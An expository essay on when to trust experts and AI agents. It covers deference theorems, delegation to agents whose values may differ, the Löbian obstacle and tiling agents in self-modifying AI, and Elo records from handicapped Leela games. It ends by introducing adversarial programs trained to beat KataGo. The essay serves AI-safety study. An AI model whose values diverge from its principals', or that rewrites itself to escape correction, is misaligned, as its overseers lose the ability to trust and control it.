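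If the bet instead loses y when it stays dry, Alice accepts at 75 per cent as long as y is below 3, and at 25 per cent only if y is below 1/3. Between those two values, handing the decision to her is worth 0.3 − 0.1y. When y is 1/2, that is 0.25, compared with 0.10 if the truster accepts the bet on her own judgement. When y is 2, it is 0.10, compared with 0 if the truster declines. The advantage falls to zero at y = 3. Above 3, Alice accepts only when she is certain, and is then always right. Below 1/3, she accepts at every forecast except 0 per cent and still does better than the truster, who would accept every time. The truster therefore never expects to do worse by handing over in advance, whatever the value of y.

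The accuracy condition also favours deferring to Alice. The truster's expected squared error about rain is 0.24 if she stays at 40 per cent and about 0.146 if she adopts Alice's probability.

### Trust about one subject

Alice's expertise covers only the weather, so if she began to forecast share prices, the truster should probably ignore her. Dorst and colleagues call trust that is limited to one subject "local". A truster totally trusts an expert about a subject if both the "at least" and "at most" forms of the inequality hold for every quantity that depends only on that subject. Most real trust is local. For example, a patient may want her doctor to choose her treatment but not her career.

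Someone who totally trusts an expert about everything, and knows that the expert has no doubts about her own expertise, must satisfy Reflection. Local trust does not require Reflection, because it does not cover bets that depend on what the expert thinks. For example, suppose a bet wins 1 if it rains and loses 2.5 if it doesn't, and is off unless Alice's forecast is exactly 75 per cent. Alice would accept this bet whenever it was on. But suppose someone who locally trusts Alice thinks the chance of rain on those days is only 70 per cent. She would expect to lose 0.05 each time, so she should let Alice handle ordinary bets on rain but decide on this one herself.

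It also follows that she can sometimes improve on Alice. For the ordinary bet with a loss of 2.5, deciding alone is worth 0, because she declines, and letting Alice decide is worth 0.05. If she can hear Alice's forecast before deciding for herself, she will accept only when Alice is certain, because she knows that Alice is a little overconfident at 75 per cent. That is worth about 0.067. The gain in accuracy is tiny, since her expected squared error falls only from 0.146 to 0.145, but a person can still have something to add on a subject where she regards an expert as her superior.

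*Local Trust* compares this to a patient who hears that a treatment has a 70 per cent chance of working and adjusts the figure for what she knows of her own medical history. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) recommends a similar approach to AI systems, in which users weigh a system's output together with their other evidence, partly so that they don't lose their own expertise. An expert's estimates can also be too cautious. The comments under *Local Trust* describe an adviser who always puts the chance of rain at 60 or 40 per cent, although the truster is certain that it will rain when the adviser says 60 and stay dry when the adviser says 40. The adviser's figures are far better for betting than a starting guess of 50 per cent, and the truster's corrected figures are perfect. How much a user can add depends on what she knows. A chess beginner has nothing to correct in an engine's output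 unless she knows of a particular flaw in the engine.

Dorst and colleagues prove that, for a single quantity, total trust and expected accuracy imply each other, as they do in general. Someone who would hand an expert every decision about a subject must also totally trust the expert about it, but in 2021 the converse was still a conjecture.

### If the expert may want something else

So far Alice has always chosen what was best for the truster. *Local Trust* does not consider an Alice who wants the truster to lose, but the table gives enough information to calculate the result. On the even bet, a hostile Alice accepts when her forecast is 25 or 0 per cent. The truster then wins on 10 per cent of all days and loses on 50 per cent, so handing over the decision is worth −0.40.

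Suppose the truster doesn't know which Alice she has, and assigns probability p to the friendly one. Handing over the decision is then worth 0.20p − 0.40(1 − p). Declining is worth 0, so handing over is better only if p is greater than 2/3. Even if she knows everything in the table and is certain that Alice is the better forecaster, she is right to keep the decision if she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Alice is against her.

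If Alice has perfect foresight, the friendly Alice accepts exactly when it will rain and is worth 0.40, while the hostile one accepts exactly when it will stay dry and is worth −0.60. The threshold for handing over the decision falls from 2/3 to 0.6, but the possible gain and the possible loss each grow by 0.20. Extra skill therefore raises the expected value of handing over if the truster thinks Alice is more likely friendly than hostile, and lowers it if she thinks the opposite. At a nine in ten chance that Alice is friendly, perfect foresight raises the value from 0.14 to 0.30, but at four in ten it lowers the value from −0.16 to −0.20.

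Asking Alice for advice is safer than handing her the decision, because the truster can ignore advice. But doubts about Alice's goal make her advice less informative. If Alice says only whether to accept, and is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, hearing "accept" leaves the truster's probability of rain at 40 per cent, both for the Alice in the table and for the Alice with perfect foresight. A truster who was certain that Alice was hostile could use her advice by doing the opposite, provided that Alice didn't expect this.

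Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, treat the general case, in which the agent may differ from the truster in values as well as beliefs. They ask when the truster should hand over every decision in a rich set. Their theorem sets a very demanding condition. If the truster learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, and then strictly preferred one option to another, the agent would have to prefer it too. The proof uses a single disagreement to construct a decision that the truster does worse by handing over. The two options in that decision differ only in the circumstances where the disagreement arises, so whenever the choice matters, the agent picks the option the truster would consider worse.

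Few agents could meet this condition, but people rarely hand over every decision. Clients let financial advisers invest their money even though the advisers charge fees that the clients would rather not pay. Herrmann and colleagues argue that handing over a particular kind of decision can be rational despite such differences. In their account, whether it is rational depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the truster's, and its reach, meaning the options available to it.

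In one of their examples, an agent's different interests outweigh his better information. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and a player can open it or leave it alone. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and averages 2. If she lets an agent decide, he first learns one of the two values that the box does not contain. If he wanted exactly what she wants, she would average about 2.33. But he gets either 4 more or 3 less than she does from opening the box, with equal chances, so he sometimes opens it when she would rather he didn't, and sometimes leaves it when she would rather he opened it. Across the twelve equally likely cases, she averages about 1.92. His information raises her average by 0.33, but his different interests lower it by 0.42, so she does slightly better deciding for herself.

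Reach, the range of options open to an agent, can outweigh both. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a truster could gain even from an agent trying to minimise her payoff, if his worst option were better for her than her own best. Greater reach can also lead to great harm, because an agent with more options may have far worse ones among them. This is a particular problem under Vingean uncertainty, because the truster may be unable to list the agent's options at all.

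Economists had studied similar trade-offs in organisations. Herrmann and colleagues cite models by Aghion and Tirole (1997) and Dessein (2002), but object that these models assume the principal, the party who delegates, knows how far the agent's interests differ from her own. They think this assumption is unrealistic for AI systems, so they treat the truster as uncertain about the agent's values.

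### A settled opinion about the expert

The 2021 equivalences assume that the expert's choices serve the truster's own preferences. They also assume that the truster already assigns a probability to each combination of what the expert might think and what might be true, as in the table about Alice. The theorems do not supply these probabilities, and without them no one can say whether the truster should let the expert decide.

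They do not require it to be correct either. Total trust depends on how the truster would respond to Alice's forecasts, not on how often it really rains. Suppose it actually rains after only 20 per cent of Alice's 75 per cent forecasts. A truster who believes the table is still rational to let Alice take the even bet, but will lose about 0.13 per bet on average. To avoid this, the truster needs evidence about Alice's record.

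Dorst and colleagues also assume that both parties have consistent probabilities over a finite set of possibilities. This assumption matters more for chess than for the weather, because in chess it would require logical omniscience, which no beginner has. To apply total trust to a real beginner, we have to treat "this move wins" as an open question, like whether it will rain. This seems a reasonable way to think about her choice, but the proofs do not cover it. The theorems also describe what an ideal reasoner should do, which may differ from how people choose among advisers. Further difficulties arise when an agent must decide whether to trust its own successor. Herrmann and colleagues make similar idealisations and admit that neural networks rarely satisfy them. They offer their results as a benchmark, and argue that if handing over every decision is hard to justify when the agent is rational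 and transparent, it will be harder still when the agent is opaque.

A truster who has no settled opinion might form one by trial and error. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a version in which she faces the same kind of decision many times, sometimes makes it herself and sometimes hands it over, and keeps track of which works out better. In their preliminary simulations this usually led her to the better policy, as one would expect when there are few possibilities and the agent's behaviour doesn't change. They add that the method becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because the failures she would learn from may be too harmful.

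## Proofs about approving an agent whose choices are unknown

The table for Alice covered every forecast she might give, but nobody could draw up such a table for Deep Blue. Its programmers ran it anyway because they understood how it chose its moves. Arbital's entry *Vingean reflection*, which is about reasoning from an agent's design to the consequences of running it, uses their decision as its first example.

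A machine has the same problem when it builds its own replacement or considers its own future. Suppose a chess program can choose to think for another minute. It cannot know in advance what it will think of, or it would not need the minute. But it should take the minute only if it expects its further thoughts to aim at winning. The truster here is the machine that has to decide, called the parent. The machine it has to judge is called the successor, and may be a new program or the parent itself a little later.

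The usual theory of rational choice does not fit the parent's position. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, contrasts the parent with a player who reasons by backward induction. That player works out what she would do at the last move in every possible case, then at the move before, and so on back to the first, so she has to settle all her later choices before she can make her first. MIRI researchers did most of the early work on the problem. MIRI's *New report*, which announces a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, gives their view that theorists need a model in which the parent does not foresee the successor's actions. They chose formal proof as the best available model of such abstract reasoning, though they doubted that real machines would act on proofs alone.

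### Actions inside quantifiers

A parent could approve a successor by going through its actions one by one: in this situation it will do a, in that one it will do b, and both are safe. To do so it would have to foresee each action. Alternatively, it could prove a single general statement:

for every action x: if the successor does x, then the successor has a proof that x is safe

Here the successor's action appears only as the variable x, governed by the words "for every". Arbital states this as a rule that a parent should talk about its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. The programmer whose chess program can output only legal moves reasons the same way. She reads the code that checks each move before playing it, and she can ignore the much more sophisticated code that chooses the moves.

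However, the general statement is about what the successor can prove, and the hard part is using it to establish what is safe, which is what the parent wants to know.

### A machine that acts only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in a 2013 draft, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it from itself or its successors.

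Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give a compact example in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their machine has a fallback action for every situation, which might be to do nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component, the suggester, may propose a different action, but only with a formal proof that the action's expected value is at least as high as the fallback's. The machine checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the fallback. Anyone who believes that the proof system proves only truths can conclude that the machine does at least as well as its fallback, without knowing what it will do.

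Suppose the suggester proposes that the machine replace itself with a successor of the same design. To justify this, the parent has to prove that the replacement is at least as good as its own fallback. It might try the following argument.

1. The successor's code shows that, whatever it observes, it will either take its fallback action or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
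2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor observes, it will do at least as well as its fallback.
4. The successor's fallback is at least as good as mine.
5. So building the successor is at least as good as my fallback.

The parent can check the first step by reading the code, and the fourth step is an assumption about the world that may well hold. The second step goes from "proved" to "true". If the parent and successor use the same proof system, the parent has to prove, within that system, that the system proves only truths.

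A self-improving machine may need proof that its reasoning is sound, even though people get by without it, because the machine may rewrite itself very often. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling its goal, the goal would survive a million rewrites only about 37 per cent of the time. Fallenstein and Soares expect such machines to use formal logic when they need very high confidence in some property of their later code.

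### Löb's theorem

A result by the logician Martin Löb makes the second step impossible. If a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can already prove S. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, defined as "if L is provable in this system, then S is true".

1. Given a proof of L, the system can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this with L itself gives a proof of S.
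2. The system can follow the reasoning in step 1. It can therefore prove "if L is provable, then S is provable".
3. Suppose it can also prove "if S is provable, then S is true". Then it can prove "if L is provable, then S is true". But that sentence is L, so it has proved L.
4. By step 1, it can now prove S.

This argument works for any statement S, including "0 = 1", so a system that could prove, for every S, that S is true if it is provable would also prove a contradiction. For the parent, S is the claim that an action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The parent would need to prove, for every action, that this claim is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove the claim itself for every action, including that burning down the laboratory is at least as good as a fallback of doing nothing.

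This is the Löbian obstacle. It arises even if the successor is an exact copy of the parent, so the parent cannot accept a successor merely because the two reason in the same system. The people who built the parent accepted its design by the same argument, but they avoided this difficulty because they believed the proof system is sound, which the system itself can't prove.

### A button that nobody presses

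Fallenstein and Soares use an example they call the procrastination paradox to show that the obstacle is more than a quirk of formal logic, and that a machine simply given permission to trust itself can fail at its goal. The machine wants someone or something to press a certain button, and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same position a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Since it trusts its later self's arguments, it concludes that waiting is safe. Its later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

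Each version of the machine trusts that the next has checked that the job will get done, so none of them does it. Under the ordinary proof system, the machine cannot trust its successor in this way and so cannot prove that waiting is safe. It therefore takes its fallback action, which in this example is to press the button, and the job gets done. A solution to the Löbian obstacle has to let the machine trust its successor enough to approve harmless rewrites, but not so much that it can put off its task forever.

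Using probabilities instead of proofs does not automatically help. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* announced a method by Paul Christiano in which a system assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that the method is subject to almost the same paradox.

### Partial ways round

The simplest repair gives the successor a weaker proof system than its parent's, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one's theorems are true. System 0 consists of the standard axioms of mathematics. System 1 adds the assumption that everything system 0 proves is true, system 2 adds the same assumption about system 1, and so on. A parent using system 7 can approve a successor using system 6. But after seven rewrites, the latest successor uses system 0 and cannot approve another in this way.

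A more promising construction runs in the other direction, with an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which can prove that whatever the next one proves is true, for a limited class of statements. These are statements that a computer could check up to any given time, such as "for every time t, the machine does not destroy the world up to time t". Many safety properties have this form, so a machine could justify any number of rewrites that preserve them.

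According to *Vingean Reflection*, two proposals avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. One is the consistency waterfall, a chain of this kind. The other is model polymorphism, which lets a system trust an exact copy of itself, but only for a subset of its goals. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a version of model polymorphism in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

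The workshop list also describes ordinary tasks that the known designs handle badly. A waterfall machine has to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code, because it can trust a slightly different machine but not itself. Most designs also can't rely on their own notes. If a machine proves a difficult theorem, writes it down and reads the note later, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but Löb's theorem stops it from concluding that the theorem is true, so it has to do the proof again.

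In a third task, the machine faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, take action a. It knows that its copy takes only actions it can prove safe, so it would save effort by doing the same. The known designs cannot do this, and a commenter thought they shouldn't, because a machine that reasoned this way could be led into any action. If a reliable predictor told it that it was about to take a, it would conclude that a was safe and take it. The list now specifies that the copy must have made the decision on its own. The button example also suggests that some machine in the chain has to do the checking.

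### Oracles that foresee everything

In all these examples, the parent has trouble because it cannot predict what an equally powerful machine will do. Another approach is to give the parent an imaginary device that can predict this.

Suppose two programs each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. If each could predict the other's definite choice, one of them would always want to change its own. A device that could predict every ordinary program would not help, because a program that consults the device is no longer an ordinary program. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) faced this problem in *Reflective Oracles* because they wanted to treat players as part of the world, like rocks or clouds. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford explained that a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in cases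 where a definite answer would cause one. In the example, both programs choose heads half the time, and each knows that the other does.

With such an oracle, agents can consistently predict other agents that also have it. In game theory, this explains how players could reach an equilibrium by reasoning. But the oracle avoids the parent's problem of approving a successor whose choices it cannot foresee. A parent with the oracle can look up the probability of each action the successor might take and evaluate each one. This doesn't show how a chess beginner, who has no oracle, could judge Deep Blue.

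### Trust as leaving the agent alone

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from a remark by Stuart Armstrong that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It replaces the machine that acts on proofs with one that maximises expected value, and presents its theorems as sketches.

By their definition, a truster trusts an agent if she would not prefer to modify it, given the opportunity. She does not have to prefer the agent's decisions to her own, as she did with the expert in the earlier discussion of total trust. Whether she trusts the agent depends on which modifications are available. If she could only repaint a machine, she may count as trusting it even though it terrifies her.

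Most decision theories fail this test even when an agent is judging its own later self. Suppose Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10. On tails it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10, so you would refuse if you followed the usual theories. An agent that follows them would therefore want to rewrite its later self before the toss so that it pays. An agent using updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. It pays the $10, so it has no need to rewrite its later self.

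The theory comes in two versions. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses a complete policy at once, which specifies a response to everything it might observe. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses each response separately when the time comes. Demski and colleagues show how choosing separately can go wrong. An agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, and is told to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent picks green twice. But if a UDT 1.0 agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red is the better bet each time, and it may get only $5.

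### Two short theorems

Theorem 1 concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on how an agent behaves and not on what goes on inside it. For example, one robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron so that it will behave differently tomorrow, while another only pretends to solder and then chooses to do tomorrow what the rewired robot would have done. The two look identical from the outside, so in a fair world they do equally well. Without some assumption like this, no such theorem could be proved, because agents might do worse simply for staying the same.

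The proof pairs each policy that involves self-modification with one that has the same outward behaviour but no self-modification. The two policies are equally good by fairness, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Fairness leaves out some ordinary reasons for changing a program, such as making the same choices with half the electricity. Demski and colleagues instead object that UDT 1.1 works out all its responses in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choice it doesn't know. In practice, no powerful agent could settle its response to every situation in advance. The theorem therefore leaves out Vinge's principle, which was the source of the problem.

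Theorem 2, which is proved by contradiction, applies to UDT 1.0, whose later choices do remain open. It adds an assumption called policy coordination, under which, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent must also judge each of that policy's actions at least as good as the action it actually takes. This rules out the trap with the buttons, where pressing green twice is the better policy but each press of green looks worse than red.

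1. Suppose that in some situation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one.
2. By fairness, the policy that only pretends to make the modification is as good as the agent's actual policy.
3. By coordination, the agent must judge the pretended action to be at least as good as the real one.
4. But the pretended action is an ordinary one, which contradicts step 1.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this either, because the agent's trust in itself follows almost entirely from the coordination assumption, which is that the agent thinks well of its own decisions. The proof never uses the procedure by which the agent makes those decisions.

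### Trusting whatever the later self will choose

In Theorem 3, the agent does reason about its own procedure. It knows that tomorrow it will take whichever action scores best by its usual rule, but not which action that will be. The theorem also allows each modification to fix only a single future response, and not to set off further modifications. For example, the robot could solder its circuits today so that it will turn left tomorrow.

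1. By a finer version of fairness, soldering is worth the same as pretending to solder, given that the robot will turn left tomorrow anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best pair of choices, an ordinary one today and any one tomorrow, that the robot could name.
3. The robot expects to do at least as well if tomorrow's choice is "whichever belongs to the best pair", although it does not know which that is. Demski and colleagues call this assumption faith in joint argmax.
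4. By a new coordination assumption, the robot is certain that this is also the choice its usual rule will select.
5. It knows that it will follow the rule. The value in step 3 is therefore just the value of its best ordinary action today, and soldering cannot beat it.

Tomorrow's action is again described only in general terms, much as it was in the quantified statement. The robot approves its later self without predicting what that self will do, and it does not have to prove that its own proofs are true.

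Step 3 is the weak point. Suppose the robot rates turning left tomorrow at 8 and turning right at 6, but rates "whatever my rule selects" at only 7 because it hasn't worked out what the rule will select. It would then rather solder itself to turn left. A logically omniscient robot would know that the rule selects left, and would rate both descriptions at 8. For a robot that isn't logically omniscient, faith in joint argmax requires rating the general description at least as high as the best action it can name. Demski and colleagues compare this to a chess player knowing how good her next move will be before she knows what it is, and call it almost a violation of Vinge's principle.

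The chess beginner has a belief like this about Deep Blue, because she rates "whatever it plays" above any move she could name. She bases that belief on what she knows about the machine's search and its record, whereas the theorem just assumes that the agent has the belief.

Theorem 4, a variant in the paper's appendix, reaches the same conclusion from slightly different assumptions, which Demski and colleagues think are less good. They also note that the proof of Theorem 3 requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, and that the known framework for doing this without contradiction is not feasible to compute. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed online document, claims that the faith assumption can fail by some margin, as long as the margin shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. If that is right, the robot would be allowed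 its 7 at first but have to get closer to 8 with experience.

### Reasoners who have not finished thinking

To do better, Demski and colleagues turn to logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A reasoner using this method may assign a 60 per cent probability to a given chess move winning, then 90 per cent after more thought. The method therefore does not require logical omniscience, which the theorems about deference to experts had to assume.

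It also needs a new standard of good reasoning. By the traditional standard, a person's probabilities are faulty if a bookmaker could offer her a set of bets that she would accept and that would together be certain to lose her money. But a bookmaker who has worked out more mathematics than she has can always do this, and it would be unfair to call her irrational for not having done the same calculations. Logical induction requires only that no betting strategy can exploit her if it is simple and takes little computing. Reasoners that meet this standard also handle many questions about their own future beliefs well.

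However, the standard applies only in the long run. A logical inductor can make any finite number of mistakes, and its early beliefs can be almost anything, so the standard gives little assurance to a truster who has to decide once. Logical induction also fits poorly with updateless decision theory, which would bind the agent to the commitments it would have made at the start, when its beliefs were nearly arbitrary. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions that might reconcile the two, and conjecture, but don't prove, that these would yield a more realistic tiling theorem.

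Abram Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), changes how an agent's actions can affect its later self. *Understanding Trust* has a special class of self-modifying actions that always work. In the new paper, any action may disrupt the agent's reasoning, and the agent estimates the probability that it will. This is closer to ordinary life, where staying up late can impair a person's judgement the next day even if she didn't intend to modify herself. In working notes posted under the username abramdemski (2025), Demski says the paper grew out of a conference talk, after which Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting separate instances of the agent communicate. In the button example, each self presses a button without knowing what the other will do, so a message between them could make green the obvious choice.

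Demski has since put questions about the ideal decision theory lower on his list. His profile for a research training programme, *Abram Demski*, describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. He asks when the first should trust the second. *What comes with cheap math?*, a 2026 essay on the same research, adds that the model might show when self-improvement in AI would go well or badly. It also says that Claude 4.8, a recent language model, has made it easier to keep progressing on the mathematics. This model suits Vingean uncertainty better than the earlier ones because neither party knows all the consequences of its beliefs, both are still learning, and the truster is no longer a copy of the agent. The profile and the essay present it as a research programme, which has not yet produced a theorem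 that tells people when to trust an AI system.

### What a person can use today

Demski and colleagues list four uses for tiling theorems. An AI system might use one to preserve its safety properties in its successors, and a theorist might use one to test a decision theory by checking whether it recommends itself. People could use them to decide when to trust AI systems, and designers could use them to build systems that are content to let people correct them or switch them off. The paper adds that the theorems have "a long way to go" before they provide significant practical advice on any of these uses. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with the research, says that if the theorems become realistic enough, people could derive principles from them for building trustworthy systems.

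The Löbian obstacle stops a machine from proving that its own proof system is sound, but it is less of a problem for a human deciding whether to trust the machine. A person who believes the system is sound can accept a machine that acts only on valid proofs. Her difficulties are more practical, since she would need a definition of "safe" precise enough for a proof and would have to know that the machine checks every action against it. Most of the machines people now have to judge are neural networks, which contain no such checking step for her to read.

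The theorems also assume that the successor shares its parent's goal. In the 2014 model, the designer specifies what counts as a good result, and the successor's proofs concern that same standard. In *Understanding Trust*, the agent and its later self share a utility function, which measures how good each result is. The parent therefore only has to ask whether the successor will choose well by that standard. A person facing a machine that somebody else trained does not know whether it shares her standard, and none of these proofs would help her find out.

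## Game records and how far a rating predicts the result

A person who can prove nothing about an agent may still know its track record. The chess beginner has never read an engine's code, but she can look up its results against other players, and her confidence about who will win usually comes from those results. RandomBlue, which chooses its moves from her own forecasts, would soon have a very different record from Deep Blue's.

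Elo ratings turn such a record into a single number for each player. What a player should score in a game depends only on d, her rating minus her opponent's:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A player rated 50 points above her opponent should average about 0.57 a game, rising to about 0.91 with a lead of 400 points and about 0.99 with 800. Players gain points when they do better than the formula predicts and lose points when they do worse, so a rating that starts out wrong should become more accurate with more games.

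The expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A player who averages 0.91 might win 91 games in 100 and lose 9, or she might win 82 and draw 18. A player rated 50 points above her opponent could average 0.57 by winning 14 games in 100 and drawing the rest. Strong players draw often, so anyone betting on a win also needs to know how often the two sides draw.

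*Playing Chess With the Devil*, a blog post from about 2015, puts the engines of the time well above 3,100, while the best humans struggled to reach 2,900. Engines have improved since. Awonder Liang was 24th in the world in April 2026 with a rating of 2718, according to The Bridge's *Harika Dronavalli stuns world No 24 Awonder Liang at Grenke Freestyle Open* (2026). Even against an engine rated 3,100, his expected score under the formula would be only about 0.10 points a game.

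The Bridge mentioned Liang's rating because he had just lost in 25 moves to a player rated 2470. The formula gave the winner an expected score of about 0.19, so one result like this is no reason to doubt the ratings. But both ratings came from classical chess, and this was a Freestyle tournament, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. The formula doesn't account for how well a classical rating carries over to Freestyle.

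### How many games it takes

Someone who doesn't understand chess can tell which of two players is stronger only by counting results. If the true gap between them is 50 rating points and there are no draws, the stronger player wins about 57.15 per cent of the games, or 7.15 percentage points more than half.

Luck can hide a difference of that size in a short match. Between equal players, the standard error of the share of wins after n games is 0.5/√n, so two standard errors are 1/√n. This equals the expected lead of 0.0715 when n is about 196, so the spectator needs roughly 200 games. The stronger player should then have won about 114 of them, and if the spectator names whoever is ahead, she will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

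The number of games needed falls quickly as the rating gap grows. The same calculation gives about 50 games for a gap of 100 points and about six for a gap of 400, though the approximation is rough for so few games. Draws also reduce the number needed, because they make the total score less variable. If half the games are drawn, she needs slightly fewer than 100 to detect a gap of 50 points.

A chess program's gain of 50 rating points is hard to notice by playing against it. In December 2025, Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs several versions of the engine Leela on his home computers, installed a new neural network in one version. He told other enthusiasts in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that it had gained about 50 points in tests against other programs. One of them, who had played about 1,400 games against the program and won a fifth of them, replied within days that he had not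 noticed any difference. He would have needed more than 300 games against the new version to detect the expected fall in his share of wins from 20 to 16 per cent.

### Leela without some of its pieces

The versions of Leela that Kaufman runs start the game with one or more of their pieces missing, to give the opponent an advantage. By 6 December 2025 they had played more than a million games on the website Lichess. These games show how large an advantage a weaker player needs before the usual prediction that the engine will win is no longer safe.

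Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, tried three of these handicaps in 2025, with results reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). He drew a match of very fast games with Leela missing its queen. With Leela missing a knight, he lost 14–2 at blitz, where each player has a few minutes. He still lost 9.5–4.5 when Leela was missing a rook, which is worth more than a knight. He had expected the rook handicap to help him more.

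Slower games are a harder test for Leela. In November 2025, 19 players at a chess club in Jerusalem played it for cash prizes, awarded for wins and draws, with 90 minutes a side plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) records 31 games that Leela played without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 71 per cent against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of about 155 points, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321. With the same handicap, it had performed at 2909 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The longer time was therefore worth almost 600 points to its human opponents.

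A performance rating is also an estimate of the break-even point, the human rating at which the two sides would score equally. The estimates for several handicaps are:

| Leela starts without | Time for each player | Human rating at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| a knight | 90 min + 30 s a move | about 2600 |
| a rook | 90 min + 30 s a move | about 2400 |
| two knights | 90 min + 30 s a move | about 2000 |
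| a queen, and the human without a knight | 3 min + 1 s a move | about 2580 (blitz) |
| a queen, Leela playing White | 3 min + 2 s a move | 2767 (Lichess blitz) |
| a queen, Leela playing Black | 3 min + 2 s a move | 2607 (Lichess blitz) |

The first three figures are rounded judgements made after the Jerusalem event. The one for two knights is the weakest, because it rests on five games, in which Leela performed at only 1743, and on a suspicion that some of its young opponents were better than their ratings. A match from January 2025 is also relevant to the first figure. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) reports that Benjamin, a grandmaster rated 2473, led Leela 4–3 in slow games at knight odds with one game left, so he had at least drawn the match. Leela has improved since then. In much faster games, of about a minute a side, *Update on playing with piece odds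 against Lc0 on Lichess* records that an early version giving a knight won 178 and drew 2 against strong players.

The last two rows use Lichess ratings and come from a survey that Kaufman cites in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. The other rows use ratings from FIDE, the international chess federation. The scales differ a great deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) converts the queen-for-knight results to several scales. The same games give Leela a rating of 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess's and 3036 on Chess.com's. Comparing an agent's rating on one scale with a person's on another could therefore produce an error of more than 400 points.

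Those results came from a public challenge in March 2026 that offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Of the grandmasters and international masters who tried, only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating was over 2700, succeeded, scoring 20–14. The runner-up scored 25–32.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) covers games between ordinary players and a version of Leela that starts without two or more pieces, sorted by handicap, time limit and the human's rating. Gillen thinks the data make Leela look stronger than it is, because people who start winning tend to stop or move on to a smaller handicap, while people who are losing find it interesting and carry on. Leela also moves quickly, and its opponents may copy it and play worse than usual. A commenter added that people probably resign early, since the games are unrated and a rematch is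 always available. Gillen guessed that the ratings he calculated from the results were a couple of hundred points too high. One person who played more than a thousand games visibly distorted one of the graphs.

These problems would affect almost any record of games in which users choose when to play. A million games make the standard error very small, but they don't remove the bias from who chose to play. The Jerusalem event was much smaller, but its prizes and fixed schedule gave people less freedom to drop out when they were winning.

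Even a novice can win with a large enough handicap. One reader of Gillen's post, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess, lost several times to Leela without its queen but won on his ninth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. He thought he won because Leela had few pieces left that could surprise him. After some exchanges, he could check each of its possible moves and make sure that none of them hurt him. The handicap both put him ahead and made the game simple enough for him to follow.

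Leela had to learn to play this way. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), its ordinary networks played much worse as more pieces were removed, and seemed to "hallucinate" the missing bishops. Volunteers then trained new networks on games against programs that imitate human players. The newer versions look for moves that people are likely to answer badly, and avoid exchanging pieces. An engine's rating in normal chess would therefore have been a poor guide to how well it played without its bishops.

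### A weak Go player that beats KataGo

In all those games, Leela faced people who were trying to play good chess. A record can be much more misleading when the opponent has studied the agent to learn how it fails. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

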